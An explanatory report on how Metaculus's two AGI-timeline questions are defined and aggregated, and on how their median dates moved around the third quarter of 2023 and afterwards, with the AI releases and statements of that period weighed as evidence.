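# Metaculus forecasts of when AGI would arrive, July to September 2023

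## What the two Metaculus questions ask and how the median date is calculated

Metaculus is a public forecasting website whose members estimate the probability or date of future events. The site combines their estimates into one forecast and scores each member once the outcome is known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. It resembles a prediction market, but its members don't trade. According to Metaculus, the site asks them for probabilities directly.

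Since 2020, Metaculus has hosted two questions on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI usually means a machine with the broad problem-solving ability of a human, rather than a system for one task such as translation or chess. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so a forecast of its date is hard to interpret without knowing the definition used. The weak AGI question (number 3479) concerns the first "weakly general" system, and the general AI question (number 5121) sets harder tests. Their dates are among the most quoted AI timelines. Both dates moved more than fifteen years earlier between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, and the quarter from 1 July to 30 September 2023 was the first chance to see whether they would keep moving earlier.

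### The resolution criteria

A Metaculus question comes with resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle it. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces those of the weak AGI question. There are four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person should pass easily:

- The system reliably passes a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, and its silver medal was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in text.
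- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set. These are sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to (a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big).
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages. That meant a score of 600 in 2016. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
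- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a LessWrong post of 7 May 2023, called the first test the hardest because it is the only one with an opponent. Unlike a fixed exam, a judge can look for whatever an improving system still does badly.

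The general AI question has four tests too, which "at least some humans" can pass. Their text appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a mirror of the question on a prediction market:

- The system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files, before judges under instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. One success is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test well designed.
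- With suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. Here too one demonstration is enough.
- On the question-and-answer data set of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, commonly known as MMLU, which covers subjects from law to physics, it scores at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first answer. Picking the best of several attempts does not count.

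Both questions require one "unified" system to pass all four tests. The system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or to report its progress aloud during a game or while building the model. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs behind a single interface. Four systems that each pass a different test would therefore leave either question open. A system that passes only three tests doesn't count either, however well it does on those, so the date of each question in effect depends on the test that takes longest to pass.

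The two questions are resolved slightly differently. A demonstration, or a confident and credible statement by the developers, settles the weak AGI question, and if people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote. On the general AI question, such a committee can also decide without a demonstration. In both cases, the date that counts is the first on which the public could learn of the system and its capabilities from a paper, talk or press release, even if the judgment comes later. A system that a company keeps private does not count until the company describes it, as Chris_Leong (2023) pointed out on the forum LessWrong in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*.

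Neither list mentions jobs or economic output, and leaving them out can make the forecast date decades earlier. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 forecasters, including 80 "superforecasters", who had been accurate in earlier contests. One question used the general AI question's Turing test, knowledge test and programming test, but replaced the robot test with Montezuma's Revenge. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, places it between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty. The superforecasters' median answer was 2060. But in a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of it by 2070. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and Hadshar notes that some of the answers contradict one another, but the gap is too wide for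 carelessness alone to explain. These forecasters evidently thought a machine could pass the tests long before it could do all human work.

### From individual forecasts to a median date

Forecasters on a date question use sliders to draw a probability distribution over time. Each distribution is built from up to five bell-shaped curves and may put some probability beyond the last date on the scale. Metaculus combines these distributions into the community prediction. The median date is the date by which the community prediction gives a 50% chance that the system has been announced. The interquartile range runs from the date by which that chance is 25% to the date by which it is 75%.

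A later version of Metaculus' weak AGI page, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, gives a median of 11 December 2026, a range from 10 September 2025 to 5 October 2029, and a count of 1,554 forecasters. The upper half of that range is more than twice as long as the lower half, and 1% of the probability lies beyond the start of 2200. A headline that gives only the median omits all of this. *Metaculus and medians* makes the same complaint about forecasts of monkeypox infections in 2022, where it estimates that the median was at least four times too low as a guide to how bad the outbreak might be. The AGI forecast is skewed towards later dates, so the mean date would be later than the median.

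Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts when it combines them. According to its FAQ, it keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and weights forecast number t in proportion to e^√t, where e is about 2.718. On a popular question, the newest forecasts therefore get much more weight than the oldest.

The weak AGI question had about 750 forecasters in the spring of 2023. With 750 forecasts, the newest 27 have about 40% of the total weight. The sum of the weights, e^√t for t from 1 to n, is close to 2(√n − 1)e^√n. The square root of 750 is 27.39 and that of 723 is 26.89, so the oldest 723 forecasts have about (25.89 / 26.39) × e^(−0.50) of the weight, which is 0.98 × 0.61, or 0.60.

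| Newest forecasts, out of 750 | Share of the weight | Share if all counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 40% | 4% |
| 54 | 65% | 7% |
| 100 | 86% | 13% |
| 200 | 98% | 27% |

Metaculus's rule of thumb is that when n people have already forecast, about √n people must forecast or update to shift the community prediction substantially. If 723 forecasters each give a 50% chance of AGI before 2032, and 27 newcomers (roughly the square root of the new total, 750) each give 80%, equal weights would raise the combined chance to 51%. Metaculus's actual weights raise it to 62%, which makes the median date earlier than 2032.

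The forecaster count is a poor guide to how many opinions determine the median, because it includes everybody who has ever forecast on the question. On a question with 750 forecasters, the hundred or so who forecast most recently have nearly all the influence, and the 550 with the oldest forecasts have less than 2% of the weight between them. This keeps the forecast current, but it also means that the median can move without anybody changing their mind, because a different sort of person forecast that month. A burst of AI news that draws in excited newcomers could make the date earlier, and a quiet period in which only the regulars return could make it later.

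Copying the community median makes it slower to change. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that the scoring then in use rewarded people for doing this. One of its authors, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought that somebody who copied without any thought could reach the top 100 within a few months. The paper adds that people who forecast this way seldom come back to update, so the community prediction becomes "sticky", or slow to take in new information. Recency weighting only partly corrects this. If most of the newest 27 forecasts on an AGI question are copies of the standing median, a large part of their 40% of the weight repeats it. Sincere forecasters can have a similar effect when they re-enter an unchanged view, because it then counts as a new forecast. Metaculus' *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* encourages this on the ground that it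 should make the aggregate more accurate, and these forecasters have at least decided afresh to keep their view. An outsider cannot tell from the median alone whether people are copying it or reaffirming their own forecasts.

According to the current FAQ, Metaculus also automatically withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime by default, unless the forecaster renews it. It is unclear whether it did this in 2023. If it did, fewer forecasts were active than the count implies, and each new one had more weight than in the example above.

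### The fall before July 2023

Three sources give the forecast dates from before the quarter. Hadshar's post appeared on 21 July 2023, but its Metaculus figures are from 31 October 2022, when the tournament's forecasters stopped updating. Chris_Leong's post is from 24 March 2023. The Decoder's news article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* is undated. Lifeboat reposted its opening under the same title on 18 July 2023, so the article existed by then, but it may have been written before the quarter. It mentions Microsoft researchers' claim, made in late March, to have glimpsed AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. It also gives October 2042 as the weak AGI date from about a year before. That date had dropped to 2028 by October 2022, so the comparison fits an article from the spring better than one from July.

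| Time of reading | Weak AGI question | General AI question |
|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022 (The Decoder) | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 (Hadshar) | 2028 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 (Chris_Leong) | a little over two years away | about ten years away |
| Probably spring 2023 (The Decoder) | January 2026 | October 2031 |

The Decoder counted 747 forecasters on the weak AGI question and attributed the shift to progress in language models, which is probably right. Most of the shift up to the spring came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the dates don't fit the popular account that ChatGPT caused it. By the release, the weak AGI date had moved about fourteen years earlier and the general AI date about seventeen. The dates in the last two rows are too coarse to show a trend. Between them, the weak AGI date seems to move a few months later and the general AI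 date a year or more earlier, but rounding could account for much of that.

Other forecasters had not moved nearly as far. On 31 October 2022, the tournament's superforecasters forecast 2060 on their question of middling difficulty, twenty years later than Metaculus's forecast on its harder question. The tournament's experts, who came from several fields besides AI, forecast 2046. Metaculus's own forecasts were also inconsistent with one another. In a comment on Chris_Leong's post, Christopher King pointed to another Metaculus question, on which the community expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weak AGI. The gap between the forecasts for weak and general AI alone was then about eight years. Another commenter attributed the inconsistency to different criteria; King replied that the criteria still implied a wait at least as long as the gap between the other two forecasts.

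On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the same post appeared as *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), Guy Raveh went further and called such forecasts no more reliable than chance. Gabriel Mukobi replied that spreading the probability evenly over all future years would surely do worse, and that the numbers were best taken as a rough average of what informed people thought. Mukobi's more modest claim is easier to defend. On that reading, the median date is a record of opinion, and changes in it are worth watching even for someone who doesn't trust the date itself.

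### The straight line of March 2023

A commenter on the LessWrong post, Gabe M, plotted every past median of the general AI question against the date of the forecast and fitted a straight line. On that line, the predicted date moved 5.5 years earlier with each calendar year. If the trend continued, on 9 October 2025 the community would be predicting that AGI would arrive that same day. An earlier pull of the data had given a rate of 6.5 years per year and a date about four months sooner.

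The writer gwern objected that the plot was shaped like an upside-down V. The predicted date had drifted later throughout 2021 and then "drop[ped] over like a stone", so a line with a break in it would fit better. Gabe M then refitted the line using only the data from 2022 onwards. In the new fit, the predicted date moved earlier by 16 years per year, which put the arrival of AGI on October 31, 2023. A third commenter, dsj, said this showed that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance, and suggested that the same points could also be read as one steep revision in early 2022 followed by a flat or gently falling line with a lot of noise.

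The arithmetic supports the objection. Traced back from October 2025, the first line puts the median at late 2039 in March 2023, when it was actually around 2033. The line missed by more than six years because it averaged a rise and a fall. The second line almost exactly matches the March 2023 median, yet its forecast was more absurd than the first line's. The table does not support dsj's flat line either, since the general AI date moved about seven years earlier between October 2022 and March 2023. The three lines gave different forecasts, and closeness of fit did not help in choosing among them.

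A more basic problem with any such line is that it assumes the revisions will continue. A forecaster who expects to name a much earlier date next year, and can already say why, ought to name it now. A long run of revisions in one direction may show that people had been too slow to react. Some on LessWrong argued this at the time, saying that anyone who had understood the earlier models should have seen GPT-4 coming. One commenter replied that most people couldn't separate real progress from hype until they could use the models themselves, which had been possible for only a few months. On either account, the revisions should stop once people have caught up. Both of Gabe M's dates have since passed, and a later version of the Metaculus page for *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* shows a median of 15 April 2030.

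## Whether the median dates moved during the quarter

Published sources do not show whether the two median dates moved between 1 July and 30 September 2023. A search of articles, forum posts and saved copies of the question pages found no value for either median from within the quarter. The nearest values it found were from several months before and after. Figures for the quarter probably still exist, because *AGI Timelines Dashboard*, an entry in the online AI risk reference work Longterm Wiki, describes a website that charts both Metaculus forecasts and offers the data for download.

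The nearest earlier readings, probably from the spring, come from The Decoder, which gave January 2026 for weak AGI and October 2031 for general AI. Lifeboat's repost of the article in July added no newer figure. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in June 2023, the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander found that the weak AGI forecast had stayed about the same since the spring of 2022, with little effect from ChatGPT or GPT-4. His description is fair for a chart that starts at 2055, but the forecast date became at least two years earlier between October 2022 and the spring of 2023, which is a large change for an event less than three years away.

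The next dated figure after the quarter is from 29 January 2024, when AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* gave a range of 2031 to 2038 for human-level AI across all the markets and forecasting sites the research group knew of, including Metaculus. In May, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quoted Metaculus's general AI median as 2032. The general AI date was therefore three to fourteen months later than it had been a year earlier. This doesn't mean that little happened in between, as the later history of the same question shows.

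### The medians since 2023

Most of the history of the median dates comes from saved copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Longterm Wiki stored two more copies, titled *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*.

| General AI: date of reading | Median date | Years away | Interquartile range | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably spring 2023 | October 2031 | 8.5 | not given | not given | The Decoder |
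| May 2024 | 2032 | about 8 | not given | not given | *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | 7.0 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 1,437 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 | not given | about 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | not given | about 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
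| Late July to late October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | about 4.2 | March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | 3.4 | not given | about 1,900 | Metaculus |

The median date moved eight months later between the readings of December 2024 and 15 March 2026, but those two readings alone don't show how much it moved in between. It moved 21 months earlier in roughly the first two months, and by February 2026 it had moved three years in the other direction. The readings on either side of the summer of 2023 are about as far apart in time, so they could also miss a swing of that size.

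Since February 2026 the general AI date has moved another three years earlier. The range has also narrowed, from almost sixteen years in December 2024 to about eight and a half in the second half of 2026. Nearly all of the narrowing was at the late end, as forecasters removed much of the probability they had put on the 2040s.

The weak AGI question followed a different course.

| Weak AGI: date of reading | Median date | Years away | Interquartile range | Forecasters | Source |
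|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably spring 2023 | January 2026 | 2.7 | not given | 747 | The Decoder |
| About December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 2.0 | September 2025 to October 2029 | 1,554 | Metaculus |
| December 2024 to early March 2025 | 14 October 2026 | about 1.7 | September 2025 to May 2029 | 1,581 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1,663 | Metaculus |
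| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.7 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 1,674 | Metaculus |
| About March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | 2.1 | not given | not given | Longterm Wiki |
| Late July to late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 1 | September 2026 to November 2029 | about 1,800 | Metaculus |

January 2026 passed without a resolution, and the question was still open at the last of these readings. That alone is weak evidence against the 2023 forecast, because even a perfect forecaster's 50% dates should pass without the event half the time. The steady shift to later dates is stronger evidence against it. The median moved about 27 months later over the roughly 35 months between the spring of 2023 and March 2026. However, the date by which forecasters were 75% sure hardly changed between the reading of about December 2024, when it was 5 October 2029, and the latest one, when it was 1 November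 2029.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Up to early 2026, both forecasts had arguably been stable, but in different senses. The general AI date had moved to either side of early 2032 but never stayed far from it for long. The weak AGI date had remained roughly the same number of years away.

A median can be stable over the quarter by staying at the same date, so that a forecast of 1 October 2031 on 1 July is still 1 October 2031 on 30 September. It can also stay the same distance away, in which case that forecast becomes 1 January 2032 by 30 September. In a looser sense, a median is stable if it moved no further in either direction than it usually does in three months.

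The second kind of stability has a bad reputation in AI forecasting. Alexander cites Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that AI is always about thirty years away. To test how closely researchers follow it, Alexander compared Katja Grace's 2016 and 2022 surveys, which asked AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones. If the researchers had simply repeated the same number of years, their predicted dates would have been six years later in the second survey. The median milestone moved three years later. The mean moved only about one year, because the second group expected a few milestones decades sooner. By the same measure, the weak AGI question was closer to Platt's Law than the researchers were, since its predicted date moved about nine months later for every twelve months that passed.

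A median date can move later without the forecaster being lazy or changing their mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance p of arriving in any month, given that it has not arrived already, and their median is eight years away. Then (1 − p)^96 = ½, so p is about 0.72%. If three months pass without AGI, the forecaster still gives each coming month a 0.72% chance, and it still takes 96 months to reach an even chance, so the median date is now three months later.

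To keep the old date, the forecaster would still have to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 93 months, which requires a monthly chance of about 0.75%. An unchanged date therefore means that the forecaster now thinks AGI is about 3% more likely to arrive in any given month than before.

How far the date should recede depends on how likely AGI had seemed in the months just past. A forecaster who was certain in July 2023 that no machine could pass the tests before 2025 learned nothing when none had passed by September, and should have kept the same date. Metaculus's forecasters as a group did give AGI some chance of arriving soon, at least later on. In December 2024, their median date for general AI was seven years away, and their 25% and 75% dates were 2.6 and 18.3 years away. A constant monthly chance with the same median would have put those two dates 2.9 and 14 years away. The actual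 forecast had a longer tail but was otherwise close to the constant-chance example, so a drift of about three months a quarter was probably the neutral result for general AI.

A drift of three months would be too small to detect in this forecast. Between 26 February and 15 March 2026, the general AI median moved seven months earlier, while the number of comments on the page stayed at 650. The weak AGI median moved only thirteen days between the July and August readings of 2025, but it has also moved by many years. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, forecasters took about twenty years off the date and then put fifteen back "for approximately no reason", in Alexander's words. Some of these movements were no doubt responses to real news, so it is hard to say how large the ordinary noise is. Still, for general AI, a change of less than a year over the summer of 2023 would mean little. Even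 exact readings from 1 July and 30 September could not have shown whether forecasters were keeping to the same date or keeping AGI the same number of years away.

### New forecasters and returning ones

The forecaster count rises when someone new joins, but not when an earlier forecaster revises a forecast. The weak AGI question had 747 forecasters in the spring of 2023 and 1,554 about twenty months later, an average of 40 new ones a month. At that rate, about 120 would have joined during the quarter. Under Metaculus's weighting, they would have had about 87% of the influence on the median at the end of September if none of the older forecasters had updated their forecasts during the quarter. But the rate probably varied, since it was down to about sixteen a month in the first half of 2025, and no count from the quarter itself is available.

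The comments are no better a guide to that summer. The weak AGI question had 682 comments by the second half of 2026, and the general AI question had 686 by December. That averages about 26 or 27 comments a quarter on each question over its lifetime.

Revisions by returning forecasters are harder to trace, but Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, described one. Kokotajlo returned to a forecast on one of these questions in April and May 2022, as the median was falling, after leaving it unchanged for about two years. In a comment that Alexander quotes, Kokotajlo said that the change came mostly from thinking the question through again. Kokotajlo added that dramatic events prompt people to do this, so revisions cluster around such events even when they are not the reason for the change. A jump in the week of a big announcement therefore need not mean that forecasters found the announcement informative.

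Other parts of Metaculus were busy that summer. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on the site from July to October. The tournament had 843 participants, more than the weak AGI question had attracted in total by the spring, and covered subjects including Big Tech, American politics, viral outbreaks and the war in Ukraine. There was also interest in AI. Metaculus' *AGI Outcomes* (2023), a series of 56 questions on what AGI would mean for humanity in the long run, is dated 9 August. NMorrison's (2023) question, *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?*, drew 226 forecasters and 51 comments in two months. The community gave a 1% chance of a "yes", and the question resolved as "no" on 5 July.

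These numbers don't show that people had lost interest in the AGI dates. Everyone who forecasts on a new question counts as a new forecaster there, while many of the site's regulars had already given an AGI date and could return to it without adding to the count. A tournament also has many questions to attract people. But it does offer results within months, which the AGI questions can't, so a member with limited time had good reason to forecast on Ukraine and leave an old AGI forecast as it was.

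### The site's record on AI by July 2023

How much a change in the medians would have mattered depends on how well Metaculus had forecast AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), published on 27 July, assessed this. Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, had commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money and horizons from six months to more than six years. For the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, the paper compared Metaculus's forecast when each question closed with the outcome.

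The forecasts narrowly beat chance. Prieto used a logarithmic score that gives zero to a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range of possible answers. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Their average was 0.701, against 2.17 for all Metaculus questions that asked for a number or a date. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than most, or that forecasters may have put less effort into them despite the prizes. An earlier, smaller set of AI questions, answered by a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.766, though on only eleven questions that asked for a number or a date.

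Other tallies gave similar results. Metaculus's own analysis of 152 resolved AI questions, summarised by Prieto, found that its forecasts were clearly better than chance but worse than on its questions as a whole. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo's comparison of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. Alexander describes the advantage on AI as about half as big, but on these figures it is 70% as big.

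It is doubtful how much of this record applies to the AGI dates. Prieto found no loss of accuracy at longer horizons, but those horizons were about two years, and the general AI median was more than eight years away. The analysis also graded the "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to members with good records. The AGI dates that people quote come from the community prediction, which does not weight members this way. The size of the crowd is not much reassurance either, since accuracy did not improve with the number of forecasters on a question, at least between 25 and 100.

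Prieto's most useful result for anyone reading an AGI date is that forecasters made errors in opposite directions. They underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. These errors offset each other, so the 69 questions together showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. On economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, forecasters were slightly too optimistic, but chance could explain the difference. Prieto had doubts about some of these measures. The computing questions included the combined power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends on when conferences fall. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

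Several of the tests in the AGI questions are benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge and programming. If forecasters made the same mistake with these as with the benchmarks in Prieto's sample, they expected machines to pass them later than they actually would. But a system has to pass every test, including assembling a model car and convincing a hostile judge that it is human, which have little in common with those benchmarks. A forecaster could therefore be years too late in predicting when machines would pass the benchmarks and still predict AGI too early.

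## What the events of the quarter implied for AGI dates

An event should move a forecast only as far as it surprises the forecaster. By July 2023, anyone who followed AI expected new language models, bold statements from company heads and more talk of regulation, and had presumably factored them into their forecasts. So even an impressive new model might not change a careful forecaster's date.

Few forecasters explained their changes in public. In *2023 in AI predictions*, a list of about twenty forecasts made that year, no forecaster credits an event from the quarter. The list is only a selection, and one commenter complained that it favoured early dates, so it doesn't prove that nobody changed their mind. Its one mention of Metaculus comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who remarked with surprise that the time left to weak AGI had fallen from 20 years to three in 18 months. His remark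 is listed under November 2026, so he probably wrote it in November 2023. Three years from then, allowing for rounding, is between the spring of 2026 and the spring of 2027. That is at least a few months later than the previous spring's forecast of January 2026, but Tegmark may have rounded more loosely, and he didn't link the change to any particular event.

### New models

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July, and Meta released Llama 2 a week later. Both are large language models, like OpenAI's GPT-4, which had come out in March. Meta also let the public download Llama 2's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for research or commercial use. In the table, the Claude 2 scores come from Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023). The rest come from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), whose GPT scores came from OpenAI.

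| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 (largest version) | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 86.4% | not given | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0% | 88.0% | 56.8% | 57.1% |
| HumanEval (Python exercises) | 67.0% | 71.2% | 29.9% | 48.1% |

Companies don't all prompt their models the same way, so a gap of a few points means little. Unlike Llama 2, Claude 2 was close to GPT-4 on these figures. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged a "large gap" between Llama 2 and GPT-4. They put Llama 2 near GPT-3.5, the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT, except in coding.

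Claude 2 improved on Claude 1.3 mainly in coding, where its score rose from 56.0% to 71.2%. It gained 2.8 points on school mathematics and 3.5 points on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Fast Company Middle East that Claude 2 felt like "a more robust, powerful model, not a step function increase".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Claude 2 was 0.1 to 0.2 "GPTs" better than Claude 1.3. If a GPT is the distance from one numbered OpenAI model to the next, that is three to seven months of progress at the pace OpenAI kept between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were about 33 months apart. Anthropic had released its first Claude in March and Claude 1.3 after that, so the improvement had taken less than four months, which is an ordinary pace or slightly better. Anthropic was also still catching up with GPT-4, which is easier than overtaking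 it. The estimate is very rough, since Mowshowitz hadn't yet tried the model and was going by Anthropic's published tests, but it gives no reason to move an AGI date far in either direction.

Neither model could have settled either Metaculus question, however high its scores, because both worked only with text and so could not pass two of the four tests on each question. For weak AGI, those were the SAT papers, given as images, and the video game. For general AI, they were the Turing test, which included images and audio, and assembling a model car.

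The models still had some way to go on the other tests. GPT-4 itself was 3.6 points short of the MMLU average that the general AI question requires, and Llama 2 was 21 points short. Claude 2 accepted up to 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), several times the length of a two-hour conversation. That removed one possible obstacle to passing the Turing test, but remembering the conversation is not the hard part of fooling a hostile judge. A forecaster who expected the video game or model car test to take longest had no reason to change the date after either release.

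Another argument is that Llama 2 mattered because Meta released its weights openly. Training the largest version took 1.7 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or nearly 200 years on a single chip. Many laboratories that cannot afford that can afford to adapt a finished model. The *Llama 2* paper makes the same case for open release, and *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) describes the wave of smaller chatbots that followed, which matched larger ones on specific tasks. On this argument, more people would do research and make more discoveries, so AGI would arrive sooner.

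The release of Llama 2's weights seems to have given forecasters little direct reason to expect AGI sooner. Both questions ask about the first system to pass, which will probably come from the frontier, and Llama 2 was well behind it. One system must also pass every test, so matching a bigger chatbot on specific tasks is not enough. Open weights could still help if outsiders found methods that the leading companies then adopted, and that possibility justified a slightly earlier forecast. But the public already had the weights of BLOOM, Falcon and the first Llama, so forecasters could have accounted for most of this before July.

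#### A robot that learned from the web

RT-2, a robot model that Google DeepMind published in late July, had more to do with the car test. Recordings of robots at work are scarce, while text and images are plentiful, so Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started with models that had learned from text and images on the web. They then trained these models on a mixture of web data and demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. They wrote each robot movement as eight whole numbers, so that the model could produce a movement the same way it produced a sentence. One number signalled whether the task was finished, six gave the change in position and angle of the robot's hand, and one set its grip.

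On familiar tasks, RT-2 and its predecessor, RT-1, both succeeded about nine times in ten. But with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. RT-2 could also follow instructions that no demonstration had covered, such as moving a can of Coke to a picture of Taylor Swift. On a set of such instructions, the best version of RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1.

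The larger of two versions of RT-2 handled unfamiliar situations better than the smaller, which suggests that progress in language and image models would carry over to robots. That was a reason to forecast an earlier date for general AI, at least for those who had expected robotics to advance separately and slowly. RT-2 also fit the requirement for one unified system that can report its progress, since one version wrote a short plan in words before it moved.

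RT-2 learned no new movements from the web. It could only apply the skills in the demonstrations, such as picking things up and opening drawers, to new situations. Brohan and colleagues found that it was poor at gripping objects by a particular part, using tools and making precise motions such as folding a towel. These weaknesses matter a great deal for the general AI question's car test, because a 1:8 scale model Ferrari has small parts that must fit together. A careful forecaster might have moved the general AI date slightly earlier after RT-2, but had no reason to change the weak AGI date, since that question involves no robot.

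### Statements about dates

On 5 July, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, to be led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the team aimed to solve its main technical problems for superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, within four years. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over the four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but "could arrive this decade".

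This roughly matched what Metaculus was already forecasting, though it may have startled readers who thought AGI was decades away. In March the site's community had expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weak AGI. Added to a weak AGI date of January 2026, that gives the middle of 2029. The word "could" is also compatible with almost any probability.

The four-year goal implied a more definite date. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then run it on vast amounts of computing power, so the researcher would have to exist before the July 2027 deadline. But this was a goal rather than a forecast, and OpenAI called it "incredibly ambitious". In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop, and had therefore chosen to prepare for superintelligence rather than AGI. It makes sense to prepare for an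 early date even if a later one is more likely. The post was also a recruitment notice, which gave OpenAI a reason to stress the urgency. Even if the automated researcher were built, it might not have been able to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, as one of the Metaculus questions required.

OpenAI's pledge of computing power to alignment implied a slightly later date for AGI, because chips used for alignment are not training a stronger model. If a company's computing power doubles every year, giving up 20% of it sets the company back by log₂(1/0.8) years, or just under four months. The delay from this pledge would have been shorter, since it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. An automated alignment researcher could probably also have done other AI research, which would have moved the date earlier.

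Half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left.

#### Amodei's two or three years

On 8 August, in the podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei thought that in two or three years a person might talk to a model for an hour and find it much like a generally well-educated human. That meant between August 2025 and August 2026. Metaculus's median forecast for weak AGI, January 2026, was near the middle of that range.

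The two forecasts were of different things, though. Amodei was describing an ordinary conversation, while the judge in a Turing test is trying to identify the machine. Amodei also said that such a model might be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. Amodei added that language models don't learn to move around in the physical world, though it might be easy to train them further to do so. DeepMind had just tried something similar with RT-2.

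Amodei had seen more of Anthropic's work than the public had, and gave reasons for the forecast. The models had been weak at mathematics and programming until that year, and Amodei no longer saw any area where they weren't improving. Amodei also expected spending on the largest models to rise by a factor of about 100. These arguments have merit, but Amodei had held much the same view of scaling (making models bigger and training them on more data) since about 2017. Anyone who knew that could have predicted the forecast, and the head of an AI company has an interest in making it. A forecaster whose date was already January 2026 therefore had little reason to change it. In a second interview three years later, Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a large margin for a forecast of two or three years.

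#### The superforecasters' later dates

The report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which came out on 10 July, pointed the other way. This was the 2022 tournament whose superforecasters expected advanced AI so much later than Metaculus did. From June to October, they and 89 experts refined their forecasts in teams over four stages. The organisers offered prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions that would take decades to settle, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting the answers of other skilled forecasters. Hadshar gives these results:

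| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% range | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |
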